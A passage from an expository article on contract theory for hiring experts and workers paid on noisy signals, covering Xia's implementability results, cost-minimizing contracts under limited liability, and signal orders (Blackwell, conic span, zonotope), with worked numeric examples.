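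Xia also shows that evenly spread noise does no harm when there are more than two states. Suppose there are three states, and the signal points to the true one 40% of the time and to each of the others 30% of the time. A contract that pays 7 if the signal points to a chosen state and charges 3 otherwise is worth 0.4 × 7 − 0.6 × 3 = 1 on average in that state, and 0.3 × 7 − 0.7 × 3 = 0 in either of the others. The firm can again build any contract by combining such contracts.

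Whether a target is "implementable" depends on how the expert breaks ties. Suppose the firm wants a verdict of "unlikely", "unclear" or "likely" on the product, with posteriors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Under any contract that implements this, the consultant is indifferent between all mixes of the three posteriors that average to the prior of 0.5. One such mix is always staying at 0.5, which takes no research. Xia proves that a target can be the expert's only best choice if and only if it is implementable, its posteriors are linearly independent and the price function is strictly convex around each of them. With two states, this allows at most two different findings, so a firm that wants three or more has to rely on the consultant to break ties in its favor.

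### A signal that cannot separate three states

An informative signal can still fail, most simply when it has the same distribution in two states. If early sales have the same distribution whether a product fails because of its price or its quality, no payment based on those sales can reward an expert for researching which of the two will cause the failure. Having fewer possible readings than states also always causes problems, because a table with a row for each of three states and a column for each of two readings cannot have three linearly independent rows.

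A subtler failure occurs in a three-state example of Xia's. With product labels attached and the numbers rounded, it looks like this:

| State | Weak sales | Middling sales | Strong sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flop | 0.586 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Modest | 0.293 | 0.414 | 0.293 |
| Hit | 0 | 0.414 | 0.586 |

The middle row is the average of the other two, even though each state has its own most likely reading and strong sales rule out a flop. A product that is certain to be modest therefore has the same distribution of sales as one that is equally likely to be a flop or a hit. Whatever the firm pays for each reading, the consultant's expected pay in the modest state is halfway between the expected pay in the other two.

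Now suppose all three states are equally likely, and the firm wants to know only whether the product will be modest or extreme. After the research, the consultant gives some probability to "modest" and splits the rest evenly between "flop" and "hit". To reward this research, the report "modest" would have to earn more on average than "extreme" if the product is modest and less if it is a flop or a hit. But when the product is modest, the average difference in pay between the two reports is halfway between the differences for a flop and a hit, so it can't be positive if both of those are negative. Every posterior of this kind implies the same sales forecast, so the consultant gains nothing by telling them apart, and no bonus can make the research worthwhile.

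The firm can still motivate research into whether the product is more likely to be a flop or a hit. One example leads to posteriors of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for flop, modest and hit, or the same numbers in reverse. For a signal with the same defect and a cost based on entropy, Xia finds that every posterior in an implementable target must have the same value of

P(flop) × P(hit) / P(modest)².

In this example, the value is 3/4 for both posteriors. Some implementable targets allow the expert's probability for "modest" to change, but only in step with the evidence on flops and hits.

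### What the expert can report

The same limit applies to reports from an expert who already has a belief. In *Elicitability*, Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023) prove that a principal who can pay an unmonitored analyst only on independent data can get the analyst to reveal only the probabilities he gives to the readings. If two beliefs imply the same forecast of the readings, any given report earns the same on average under both, so no contract can separate them. With the table above, this is true of a consultant who is sure the product will be modest and one who is torn between a flop and a hit.

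Their main example is a drug company that reports to a regulator on the fraction of patients a new drug helps. The regulator can run only one trial, on one randomly chosen patient. This is far too little data to estimate the fraction, but scoring the company's report against the result with a Brier score is enough to get its honest average estimate of the fraction. The result does not show how sure the company is. A company that knows the drug helps exactly half of patients gives the trial a 0.5 probability of success, and so does a company that thinks the drug is equally likely to help everyone or nobody.

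A second patient lets the regulator tell these two beliefs apart, because the chance that both trials succeed is 0.25 under the first and 0.5 under the second. The regulator can therefore elicit the variance as well as the mean. But Azrieli and colleagues show that no finite number of trials is enough to elicit the median or the most likely value, because the fraction can take infinitely many values.

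Additional readings do solve the problem when the number of states is limited. If there are n states, each with a different distribution of readings, n − 1 independent readings are enough to elicit the expert's full belief. In the flop, modest and hit example, the firm could use sales from two regions, provided the regions' errors are unrelated. A modest product then has strong sales in one region and weak sales in the other 17% of the time, which never happens with a flop or a hit. The three rows of the larger table, which covers both regions, are linearly independent, so by Xia's result the firm can also motivate any feasible research.

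Occasionally, a contract based on a single reading can elicit everything the analyst believes. Suppose an army has an unknown number of tanks, numbered from 1 upwards, and the principal will see the number of one tank chosen at random. A bet pays 1 if this number is 1 or 2, loses 2 if it is 3, and pays nothing otherwise. If there are at most two tanks, the bet always pays 1. If there are five, it pays (1 + 1 − 2)/5 = 0 on average, and the average is also 0 for any other total above two. The bet's expected value to the analyst is therefore the probability they assign to there being at most two tanks. Similar bets exist for every other number, and Azrieli and colleagues prove that one contract can elicit all these probabilities together, even though one tank's number is a poor basis for estimating the total.

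This difference between estimating and paying leads to a new way of ranking signals. Signal E ranks above signal F in the column space order if Col(E) contains Col(F), or equivalently if F = EM for some matrix M. Garbling is the special case in which the entries of M are probabilities. Azrieli and colleagues introduced the order for elicitation, and Xia proves that it also determines which signal can motivate more kinds of research. The higher-ranked signal can motivate all the research that the other can, for every prior and cost function.

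Some noise has no effect on a signal's place in this order. Suppose the regulator's trial gives the true result 90% of the time and a coin toss otherwise. The result is a worse guide to the drug, but the regulator can adjust the payments to undo the noise and elicit exactly what it could before. Adjusted payments can also undo the noise from a clerk who reverses a quarter of the sales readings, but not from one who reverses half, because the readings then carry no information. The order doesn't account for what the payments cost, and undoing the noise may take fines or larger sums.

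More data also don't make it possible to punish lies harder if honest reports must earn the same on average. Azrieli and colleagues compare one trial with ten when the regulator wants only the mean. If an honest company earns the same on average under both contracts whatever its belief, any lie also costs it the same under both. In Wang and Yu's picture, the convex curve is the average pay for honesty, and it determines the tangents, which give the average pay for lies.

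### Two older rank conditions

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) use a similar condition to study repeated games in which players see only a noisy public signal of what everyone did. They require the signal distributions produced by a player's possible actions to be linearly independent, so that any deviation by one player changes the distribution. Xia's condition serves the same purpose for states instead of actions, ensuring that different beliefs about the states imply different forecasts of the readings.

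Crémer and McLean (1988) ask when an auctioneer can capture all of the bidders' gains by having them bet on each other's valuations. In Xia's setting, their condition would require the expert's forecasts of the readings to be linearly independent across findings, so it depends on the expert's table as well as the signal's. Neither condition implies the other. With two states and a 70% accurate signal, Xia's condition always holds, but Crémer and McLean's fails if the expert can reach three different findings, because three forecasts of two readings cannot be linearly independent. With the flop, modest and hit table, Xia's condition fails, but Crémer and McLean's holds for a study with two findings that lead to different sales forecasts.

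Azrieli and colleagues add that Crémer and McLean's condition cannot hold if the expert's degree of certainty can take any value. The condition requires that no type's forecast be a mixture of other types' forecasts, but a half-sure expert's forecast is a mixture of those of experts who are certain. In Xia's model, the principal cannot capture all the gains regardless, because limited liability means the expert cannot be made to pay for losing bets.

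## What is the cheapest contract when the expert cannot be fined?

If paying on a noisy signal can motivate a piece of research, many contracts will do so, and some cost far more than others. Suppose the firm starts from even odds that the product will be profitable, and wants a study that will leave the consultant putting the chance at either 90% or 10%. Suppose also that reaching a belief x costs (2x − 1)²/2, in any unit of money, so staying at 0.5 costs nothing and the study costs 0.8²/2 = 0.32.

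The slope of this cost curve is 2(2x − 1), or 1.6 at x = 0.9. The tangent at 0.9 therefore has a height of 0.32 − 0.9 × 1.6 = −1.12 at probability 0, and 0.32 + 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.48 at probability 1. With the unprofitable state first, the marginal-cost vectors are

finding "unprofitable": (0.48, −1.12)

finding "profitable": (−1.12, 0.48).

They differ by 1.6 in each state, so a correct report must earn the consultant 1.6 more on average than a wrong one. (The curve is not infinitely steep at its ends, but that matters only for targets that rule out a state.)

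### If the firm could pay on the truth

Suppose first that long-run profits are contractible. Xia, Sharma, Tsakas and Voorneveld (2024) showed in *Procuring Unverifiable Information* that the firm can then motivate any feasible learning. Whitmeyer and Zhang, who have the same result, add that the learning the firm wants determines how much more one report must pay than another in each state, but not the level of pay, so the firm still has one number to choose for each state. If the expert cannot be fined and has little to gain elsewhere, the firm does best to set these numbers so that the worst-paid report in each state earns zero.

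In the example, the firm pays 1.6 for a correct report and nothing for a wrong one. The consultant is right 90% of the time, so earns 1.44 on average. Research costs the consultant 0.32, which leaves a rent of 1.12.

In Clark and Reggiani's adviser example, the investor likewise cut the adviser's pay until the wrong recommendation earned zero in each state. According to Whitmeyer and Zhang's summary of Clark and Reggiani's general result, every Pareto-optimal contract (one that can't be made better for one side without hurting the other) consists of a share of output, a transfer that depends only on the state, and a distortion. The investor's reduction in pay is such a transfer, and limited liability determines how large it can be.

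If the firm could fine the consultant, it could again subtract the rent from both payments and pay only the first-best cost. The consultant would then get 0.48 for a correct report and pay 1.12 for a wrong one, which are the entries of the marginal-cost vectors. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that the first-best cost is enough for a risk-neutral expert even if she can walk away after seeing the findings. In the example, the consultant expects 0.32 after either finding, so she has no reason to leave before reporting.

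Harris and Raviv's solution is to sell the project to the consultant for a fixed sum. But if she can still withdraw after doing the research, she will hand the project back whenever the findings are bad. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that the sale then reaches the first-best cost only by coincidence.

The firm can also achieve the first-best cost without fines if the expert has good alternatives. A consultant who could earn v elsewhere would charge at least v plus the cost of the research even if the firm could watch her work. The contract that pays 1.6 for a correct report leaves her 1.12 above her costs, so if v is at least 1.12, the firm pays no more than it would if it could watch her. With this cost curve, the same is true of a study with accuracy (1 + A)/2 if v is at least A + A²/2. A consultant who could earn 0.5 elsewhere therefore gets no rent for any study up to about 71% accuracy.

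### The parts of a working contract

Now suppose the firm has only the early sales data. Xia's Theorem 2 describes every contract that motivates a given target. For each report k, the list of payments has the form

tₖ = E⁻gₖ + z + wₖ.

The term E⁻gₖ supplies the incentive. E⁻ is the pseudo-inverse of the signal's table, which is the ordinary inverse if the table has one. Otherwise, E⁻gₖ produces the state-dependent payoff closest to gₖ that the signal allows. This payoff may differ from gₖ, but for an implementable target it differs by the same amount for every report, so the differences between reports are still correct.

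The list z gives a bonus for each reading, whatever the expert reports. Like any payment on sales alone, it doesn't affect the research. The bonuses can be negative, which lets the firm take money back.

Finally, wₖ is a side bet that the firm attaches to report k. Its expected value must be zero in every state, which we write as Ewₖ = 0. Learning about the state therefore doesn't change the bet's expected value, so the bet doesn't affect the research either.

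With a 70% accurate signal, no side bet is possible. The inverse table from the surrogate scores has 1.75 on the diagonal and −0.75 elsewhere. For the report "profitable", the incentive payment after weak sales is 1.75 × (−1.12) − 0.75 × 0.48 = −2.32, and after strong sales it is −0.75 × (−1.12) + 1.75 × 0.48 = 1.68. Since the lowest payment after each reading is −2.32, the firm must add 2.32 to every payment.

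| Report | Incentive payment, weak sales | Incentive payment, strong sales | Final pay, weak sales | Final pay, strong sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unprofitable" | 1.68 | −2.32 | 4 | 0 |
| "Profitable" | −2.32 | 1.68 | 0 | 4 |

The firm therefore pays 4 when the report and the sales data agree. They agree 66% of the time, so the average payment is 2.64, which covers the research cost of 0.32 and leaves the expert a rent of 2.32.

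This is Xia's Proposition 2 at work. When the signal's table has linearly independent rows (full row rank), he sets z to minus the smallest incentive payment after each reading, so that at least one report earns zero whatever the sales data turn out to be. The firm cannot go lower. To keep the incentives intact, it would have to cut the pay for both reports after a given reading by the same amount, and one of them is already at zero. If G is the table whose columns are the vectors gₖ, the minimum cost is

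cost of the research − (average over the readings of the smallest entry in each row of E⁻G),

or 0.32 + 2.32 in the example.

A correct report now earns 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The gap is 1.6, exactly as when profits were contractible, but both amounts are 1.2 higher. Noise therefore costs the firm 1.2, and the remaining 1.12 of rent would be there with a perfect signal. (In his own two-state example, Xia uses the word "rents" only for what a wrong report earns, which is the 1.2.)

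For this cost curve, the bonus is 2A/Q and the average payment is A/Q + A². The table keeps the target at 90% accuracy.

| Signal's accuracy | Bonus for agreement | Average pay | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6 | 1.44 | 1.12 |
| 70% | 4 | 2.64 | 2.32 |
| 60% | 8 | 4.64 | 4.32 |
| 55% | 16 | 8.64 | 8.32 |

As with the entropy cost, the firm pays more than it would for all-or-nothing research. With the 70% signal, an all-or-nothing study costing 0.32 would need a bonus of 2, and the firm would pay 1.32 on average, which is half of what it pays here.

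When research was all or nothing, an uneven prior called for unequal bonuses. Here the contract depends less on the firm's prior. If the prior is 0.3 instead of 0.5 and the cost curve has the same curvature, the tangents at 0.1 and 0.9 still differ by the same amounts, so the bonus for agreement is still 4 and the average payment is still 2.64. Only the split between research cost and rent changes, because research that starts from 0.3 costs 0.24, leaving a rent of 2.40.

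### Paying for "unclear"

The cheapest contract sometimes pays for more than agreement. Suppose the firm also accepts the verdict "unclear", and wants the consultant to reach it half the time, with a belief of 0.5. The tangent at 0.5 is flat at zero, so the incentive payment for this report is zero after either reading. The firm adds the same 2.32 as before, so it pays 2.32 for "unclear" whatever happens to sales.

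The consultant now does half as much research on average, at a cost of 0.16, but the firm's payment falls only from 2.64 to 2.48. The rent stays at 2.32 because it depends on the most extreme beliefs in the target, not on how often the consultant reaches them. Xia points out that the principal's cost, unlike the expert's, is not an average of amounts assigned to the beliefs, and that it does not always rise when the target becomes more informative.

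The firm can get the same information for much less by tossing a coin and commissioning the two-finding study only if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the firm stays at 0.5 and pays nothing, so it pays 1.32 on average. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that, when the state is contractible, randomizing over contracts never costs more than putting all the findings into one contract, and the principal never needs a contract with more findings than there are states. With two states, the firm therefore doesn't need to pay for "unclear", as long as it can randomize and the consultant sees the result of the coin toss before starting work.

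### When side bets save money

Sales figures usually come in finer grades than "weak" and "strong". Suppose the firm can distinguish four.

| State | Very weak | Fairly weak | Fairly strong | Very strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprofitable | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Profitable | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

If the firm merged the two weak grades and the two strong ones, it would have the 70% accurate signal again and would pay 2.64. If it uses all four grades and follows the formula in Proposition 2, it pays 4.8 for the report "profitable" after very strong sales and 1.6 after fairly strong ones. The payments for "unprofitable" mirror these after weak sales. The firm then pays 2.24 on average.

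Full row rank rules out side bets only if there are no more readings than states, a condition Xia's statement of the result omits. Here, a bet that wins 1 after fairly weak or very strong sales and loses 2 after fairly strong ones has an expected value of 0.2 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0 if the product is profitable and 0.3 + 0.1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0 if it is not. The table shows the result when the firm attaches 0.533 of this bet to the report "profitable" and its mirror image to "unprofitable".

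| Pay for "profitable" | Very weak | Fairly weak | Fairly strong | Very strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 2's formula | 0 | 0 | 1.60 | 4.80 |
| Side bet | 0 | +0.53 | −1.07 | +0.53 |
| Sum | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 5.33 |
| After the firm's cut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.33 |

After the side bets, the expert receives 0.53 at either of the two middle readings, whichever report they made. The firm can cut these payments to zero without affecting incentives. The average payment then falls to 1.97, about 12% less than under the formula and 25% less than with merged grades.

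The firm saves money because it now ties the reward to better evidence. Very strong sales are four times as likely for a profitable product as for an unprofitable one, but fairly strong sales are only 1.5 times as likely, so a payment for fairly strong sales often goes to a consultant whose report was wrong. The drawback for the consultant is that she gets paid less often. Under the cheapest contract, she earns nothing 63% of the time even though she does the study and reports it honestly.

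Side bets are also possible when the rows of the table are dependent. In the flop, modest and hit example, a bet that wins 1 after weak or strong sales and loses 1.41 after middling ones is worth zero on average in all three states. There is then no simple formula for the cheapest contract, but Xia reduces the search to a linear program, which minimizes a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear conditions. The unknowns are z and the side bets. The conditions are that each side bet is worth zero on average in every state and that no final payment is negative. Standard software solves such programs quickly, and the same method handles tables with more readings than states.

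### When the measurement depends on the advice

The consultant's report doesn't affect Xia's sales data. But when an investor trades on an expert's advice, the signal is the portfolio's value, which depends on both the state of the market and the expert's recommendation. *Incentivizing Truth Exploration and Honest Reporting* (Shao and Fang, 2025) studies this case with an expert who either discovers the truth or learns nothing. More effort makes discovery more likely but costs the expert more.

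They first assume that the principal eventually sees the true state. They prove that any contract can be turned into one that pays only for correct reports, without reducing the principal's profit. The principal drops the payments for reports the expert never sends and moves the largest remaining payment in each state to the correct report. She then adjusts the amounts so that an expert who has found nothing sends whichever report harms her least.

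This also makes the best contract easier to compute. With three levels of effort and five states, searching every possible pattern of behaviour would mean checking 46,875 cases, while Shao and Fang's algorithm solves 15 linear programs.

For a principal who sees only a noisy result, Shao and Fang simplify the expert's choice to learning the truth at cost c or learning nothing. They propose a "Bounded Dirac Delta" (BDD) contract, which pays a fixed sum if the result falls within a narrow band around the value expected if the report is correct.

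For example, suppose the market has two equally likely states, and the investor's portfolio gains 1 on average if the expert names the right state and 0 otherwise. The noise in the gain has a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero, and its average size is 0.5. The investor pays the expert if the gain is close enough to 1.

| Band around 1 | Payment | Chance of payment after honest work | Average pay |
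|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 4.2c | 63% | 2.67c |
| ±0.1 | 13.0c | 18% | 2.35c |
| ±0.01 | 117c | 2% | 2.32c |

A gain of exactly 1 is about 7.4 times as likely after a correct report as after a wrong one. Within the band, values below 1 are weaker evidence, so a narrow band wastes less money on wrong reports. Any contract that gets the expert to work and report honestly must pay at least 2.31c on average here. Narrowing the band to ±0.1 achieves most of the saving. Narrowing it further to ±0.01 saves less than 2% more and requires a payment nine times as large.

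Shao and Fang prove that the BDD contract's profit falls short of the best honesty-inducing contract's profit by at most a constant divided by B, the largest payment the principal can make, once B is large enough. The constant grows with the square of the expert's cost and is larger when one of the states is rare. In the example, the limit is about 172c²/B, or 0.17c if B is 1,000c. The actual shortfall is then about 0.002c, far below the limit.

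The guarantee requires roughly Laplace noise. It does not cover normally distributed noise, because a gain well above 1 is then stronger evidence of a correct report than a gain of exactly 1, yet the BDD contract pays nothing for it. Shao and Fang have a separate result for this case, in which the shortfall disappears as the noise shrinks.

They also ran simulations with five equally likely states, a research cost of 0.2 and a random table of the principal's gains. They tested three levels of Laplace noise and three of normal noise. Profits approached the theoretical upper limit as the cap on payments rose. In one Laplace case, a low cap made the contract worse than hiring nobody, in which case the algorithm offers no contract. These are calculations for one random table, so they show that the method can work but not how it performs with real experts.

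The principal can sometimes do better with a contract that lets the expert lie. In a counterexample by Shao and Fang with four equally likely states, the principal gains 1 from the report "state 1" whatever the truth is. Her gain is therefore no evidence of whether that report was correct, and an expert who has done no research can collect the payment for it every time. The report "state 2" also gains her 1 in states 1 and 2, but nothing in the other two. She can save money by paying slightly less for "state 1" and letting the expert report "state 2" when the true state is either 1 or 2. Her average payment for research that costs 1 falls from 1.67 to 1.59, and she loses nothing from the lie. Shao and Fang prove that an honest contract is optimal if every wrong report does enough damage.

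### When being right is the wrong test

An expert who recommends for or against a project that will be either profitable or not should be paid when events confirm the advice. Gromb and Martimort (2003) establish this result in *The Organization of Delegated Expertise* and call it the "Principle of Incentives for Expertise." Köhler (2004) shows in *Optimal Incentive Contracts for Experts* that the principle can fail when the state is a number on a continuous scale.

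Suppose the consultant has to forecast annual demand, and her pay can depend on what demand turns out to be. Before the study, the firm's estimate is 100, with a standard deviation of 20. The study produces a figure that equals true demand plus an error, also with a standard deviation of 20. If the study finds 140, the best estimate is 120, halfway between the finding and the firm's earlier estimate, so the consultant should recommend 120. Köhler's optimal contract pays her if demand turns out to be 140, and nothing if it is 120.

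To see why, let τ be the study's precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. If true demand is D, the probability density of finding s is

√(τ/2π) × exp[−τ(s − D)²/2].

A small increase in precision changes this density, in proportion to its size, by

1/(2τ) − (s − D)²/2

per unit of precision. This is largest when D = s. In the example, it is 200 if demand matches the finding of 140. If demand is 120, it is 200 − 200 = 0, because an error of 20 is just as likely after a slightly more careful study as before. A payment in that case would give the consultant no reason to be more careful, even though her recommendation was exactly right.

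The payment must depend on the finding, since demand is much less likely to be 140 than 100. Köhler's contract makes the payment inversely proportional to the prior density, so a correct finding of 140 pays about 7.4 times as much as a correct finding of 100. This cancels the effect of the prior on the consultant's choice of report, so she does best by naming the level of demand that makes her finding most likely, which is the finding itself.

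With these numbers, paying a fixed sum for a confirmed recommendation provides half as much incentive per unit of average pay as Köhler's contract. If the cost of research is proportional to its precision, the firm pays twice that cost under Köhler's contract and four times that cost under the fixed-sum contract.

Nobody can carry out the contract literally, because demand will almost never match a finding exactly. Köhler suggests reading it as a payment made when demand falls in a small interval around the finding. If findings can be arbitrarily extreme, the firm would also have to cap the range of findings it pays on. Rarer findings pay more, so each range of findings of the same width adds the same amount to the average payment, and without a cap the total has no limit. The exact figures are therefore best treated as a limiting case.

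Noise moves the target even further from the recommendation. When the state is not contractible, Köhler has the principal check each expert's finding against another's. If the other expert's error also has a standard deviation of 20, a consultant who finds 140 gets paid when the other finds 180. The average of 140, 180 and the prior of 100 is 140, so the consultant's finding is then the best estimate of demand. If both experts find 140, neither earns anything. If research costs are proportional to precision, each expert is paid on average three times the cost of the research, compared with twice when demand is contractible.

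The number of states does not by itself explain why Köhler disagrees with Gromb and Martimort. Shao and Fang allow any finite number of states and still find that paying for correct reports is optimal if the principal sees the truth. Their expert learns either the answer or nothing, so an expert who learns the answer recommends exactly what he found. In Köhler's model, the recommendation is a compromise between the finding and the prior, and the part that comes from the prior is not evidence of work.

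The two can differ even with two states. If one product in five succeeds and the consultant's study is 70% accurate, a favourable finding raises the chance of success only to about 37%. If the firm wants better than even odds before it launches, she should still advise against launching. But to motivate the study, the contract has to reward her when strong sales follow a favourable finding. In the two-state example at the start of this section, each finding leads to a different recommendation, so the problem does not arise.

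Köhler's contract also requires the firm to know how precise the study is. A finding of 140 implies a best estimate of 120 if the study is as precise as the prior, but 130 if it is three times as precise. A firm that does not know the consultant's costs cannot tell how carefully she worked, so it may not know which estimate to use. It could ask her to report the precision too, which works if she has no reason to lie. But she may want to look more accurate than she is, perhaps to win future clients.

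If the firm instead pays a fixed sum for a correct recommendation, the consultant does the weighting herself and reports the best estimate, whatever her precision. The firm can use this advice directly, but the consultant has less incentive to work carefully. Köhler finds that when the firm cannot separate careful experts from careless ones, the best contract pays for an outcome between the finding and the recommendation. The more the firm's uncertainty about the expert's costs matters, the closer this outcome is to the recommendation, which may be why so many real contracts pay experts for being right.

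## Which of two noisy signals is the better one to pay on?

So far we have taken the firm's signal as given, but in practice a firm can often choose which signal to pay on. Early sales, customer surveys and return rates are all related to long-run profits, and a contract could refer to any of them. The best choice depends on how a signal errs as well as how accurate it is. One signal might be wrong equally often about good and bad products, while another usually gives no reading but is reliable when it gives one. The best choice also depends on the work being paid for, because a signal that makes it cheaper to pay a producer can make it more expensive to pay an expert.

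### Signals made by adding noise

In the last section, the 90% accurate study cost the firm 2.64 on average with the original sales data (a bonus of 4), and 4.64 with data as noisy as the careless clerk's (a bonus of 8).

A firm with the original data could copy the clerk by reversing a quarter of the readings at random. A consultant whose report agrees with the original data would then get the 8 three quarters of the time, and one whose report disagrees would get it a quarter of the time. Since the consultant cares only about averages, the firm can skip the randomizing and pay 6 for agreement and 2 for disagreement. It still pays 0.66 × 6 + 0.34 × 2 = 4.64 on average. But the consultant now always gets at least 2, so the firm can take 2 off both payments without changing the incentive, which leaves the original contract at an average cost of 2.64.

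The first half of this argument works for any garbling. A firm with the original signal can imitate every contract it could have written on the garbled one, so the original never costs more. The statistician David Blackwell studied this way of ranking signals in the early 1950s, and economists call it the Blackwell order. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains his proof that every decision maker does at least as well with one signal as with another exactly when adding randomness to the first can produce the second. Xia reports that Grossman and Hart (1983) showed that a signal higher in this order is also never worse for motivating hidden effort, if the cost of effort is separate from the agent's taste for money.

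With two states and two readings, comparing likelihood ratios is a quick way to test whether one signal is a garbling of another. Each reading of a garbled signal is a mixture of the original readings, so its likelihood ratio must lie between theirs. In the original data, the ratios are 2.33 for strong sales and 0.43 for weak ones. In the clerk's data, they are 1.5 and 0.67, both inside that range. If each of two signals has one reading that is stronger evidence than either reading of the other, neither is a garbling of the other, so Blackwell's order does not rank them.

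### Three measures of a worker's project

Many pairs of signals are like this, and Xia's 2026 paper looks for orders that can rank more of them. It deals with producers, whose work changes the state. In its main example, a firm hires a worker for a project that can turn out "left" or "right". The worker chooses an effort level a between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of "right", and the effort costs him a². The firm wants a = 1 but can't observe the outcome itself. It can pay on one of three measures:

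- The 70% measure always points left or right, and is correct 70% of the time.
- The half-blank measure gives no information half the time. Otherwise it points left or right, and is correct 80% of the time.
- The graded measure always points left or right, and also shows whether the evidence is strong or weak, which are equally likely. Strong readings are correct 80% of the time and weak ones 60%.

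The graded measure has the same table as the four grades of sales in the last section. Ignoring the grades turns it into the 70% measure, and merging the two weak readings turns it into the half-blank measure, so it is above both in Blackwell's order. That order does not rank the other two against each other. The 70% measure always provides some evidence, while the half-blank measure provides better evidence but only half as often.

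As a approaches 1, a small increase in effort costs the worker 2 per unit of probability. The firm must therefore make "right" worth at least 2 more to him than "left", on average, for a = 1 to be his best choice. If the worker is risk-neutral and the firm can't fine him, the cheapest way to do this is to pay him only after the reading that is the strongest evidence for "right".

With the 70% measure, a payment t after a "right" reading is worth 0.7t on average if the outcome is right and 0.3t if it is left. The difference is 0.4t, so the firm has to pay 5. The worker makes sure that the outcome is right, so he receives this 70% of the time, and the firm pays 3.5 on average. With the half-blank measure, the difference is 0.4t − 0.1t = 0.3t, so the payment rises to 6.67, but the worker receives it only 40% of the time and the average cost falls to 2.67. The graded measure also costs 2.67,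 because the firm pays only after its strong "right" reading, which has the same probabilities.

If a reading's likelihood ratio is L, paying on it costs L/(L − 1) per unit of incentive. The "right" reading of the 70% measure has a ratio of 2.33 and costs 1.75 per unit. A reading with a ratio of 4 costs 1.33 per unit. Even a perfect measure would cost 1 per unit, or 2 in total, although the effort costs the worker only 1.

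### How strong the evidence can get

The firm's average cost depends on how strong the evidence is, but not on how often it appears. Suppose an audit reveals the project's outcome without error but takes place in only 1% of cases. The firm would have to pay 200 when an audit finds that the outcome is right, and its average cost would be 2, the same as with a perfect measure. A measure that always gives a reading and is right 99% of the time would cost slightly more, 2.02.

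Xia's conic span order ranks one signal above another if the first signal's conic span contains the second's. A signal's conic span is the set of state-dependent payoffs that the principal can create with non-negative payments. Xia proves that one signal ranks above another exactly when it costs no more to pay on in every problem with a risk-neutral producer and limited liability. If neither signal ranks above the other, each is cheaper than the other for some job.

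In matrix form, E ranks above F if F = EG for some matrix G with no negative entries. Blackwell's order also requires each row of G to add up to one, while the column space order allows any G. One G that produces the 70% measure from the half-blank one has 5/3 and 1/3 in the row for "left", 1/3 and 5/3 in the row for "right", and zeros in the row for the blank reading. Every nonnegative G that does this has an entry of at least 4/3, so none of them is a garbling, but the firm can still use them to copy contracts.

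For example, the payment of 5 on the 70% measure is worth 1.5 on average if the outcome is left and 3.5 if it is right. With the half-blank measure, the firm can match these averages by paying 8.33 after "right" and 1.67 after "left". The payment after "left" weakens the incentive, so the firm can then save money by dropping it and lowering the payment after "right" to 6.67. Copying in the opposite direction fails because, to reproduce the half-blank measure's cheapest contract on the 70% measure, the firm would have to pay 4.17 after "right" and fine the worker 0.83 after "left".

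The comparison is easier to check in terms of beliefs. Starting from even odds, the 70% measure moves the probability of "right" to 0.3 or 0.7, and the half-blank measure moves it to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The range from 0.2 to 0.8 contains the range from 0.3 to 0.7, so the half-blank measure ranks higher. With more than two states, the posteriors are points in a higher-dimensional space, and we compare the shapes they span instead of the ranges.

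### When payments have a ceiling

An agent might reasonably doubt that a firm will pay 200 for a job that costs 1, and many firms couldn't afford to. Suppose instead that no payment can exceed some cap.

| Measure | Average cost, no cap | Cap of 6 | Cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Half-blank | 2.67 | impossible | impossible |
| Graded | 2.67 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

With a cap of 5, the half-blank measure can make "right" worth at most 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 more than "left". That is 0.5 too little, so the firm can motivate an effort of at most 0.75. The graded measure still works, because the firm can also pay 5 after the weak "right" reading. This reading adds the missing 0.5, but each unit of incentive from it costs 3. The total cost is 3.5, so the firm loses everything it gained from the grades.

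The half-blank measure is still cheaper if the firm wants less effort, so neither measure is always better when payments are capped. To motivate an effort of 0.75 under the same cap, the firm pays 1.63 on average with the half-blank measure and 2.25 with the 70% measure.

The zonotope order allows for this. A signal's zonotope is the set of state-dependent payoffs that payments between 0 and 1 can create, and raising the cap to 5 scales the set by a factor of five. One signal ranks above another if its zonotope contains the other's. The graded measure ranks above the other two signals, and neither of those ranks above the other.

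Xia proves that the zonotope order also determines which signal costs less when the agent may have any attitude to risk. Risk aversion can act like limits on pay. Above a certain income, extra money may be worth almost nothing to the agent, which acts as a cap, and a large fine may be so painful that he would rather not take the job. If the worker values a payment t at √t, for example, the 70% measure costs 17.5, the half-blank measure 17.8 and the graded measure 15.5. The half-blank measure loses its advantage because the reward has to be concentrated in one large, infrequent payment, whereas under the graded measure some of it can be paid for the weak reading.

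To prove this, Xia fixes an average budget and asks which state-dependent payoffs each signal can produce within it. The budget matters because, under risk aversion, a payoff that is lower for the agent is not necessarily cheaper for the principal. Xia shows that a signal with a larger zonotope can produce a larger set of payoffs from any budget. By paying on that signal, the principal can therefore keep the agent's payoffs and behaviour the same without spending more. The same orders also rank signals by profit when the principal chooses how much effort to ask for.

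### Where this differs from Blackwell

The zonotope order is the same as Blackwell's when there are two states, but with three or more it can rank pairs of signals that Blackwell's cannot. Xia illustrates this with an example from Bertschinger and Rauh (2014), restated here for a project with three possible outcomes. A "revealing" measure shows the true outcome half the time and is blank otherwise. An "excluding" measure rules out one of the two outcomes that did not occur, chosen at random.

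The excluding measure is better for some decisions, such as naming an outcome that did not occur. With three equally likely outcomes, someone using the excluding measure always succeeds at this, while someone using the revealing measure succeeds five times in six, because they have to guess when it is blank. The excluding measure therefore can't be a garbling of the revealing one.

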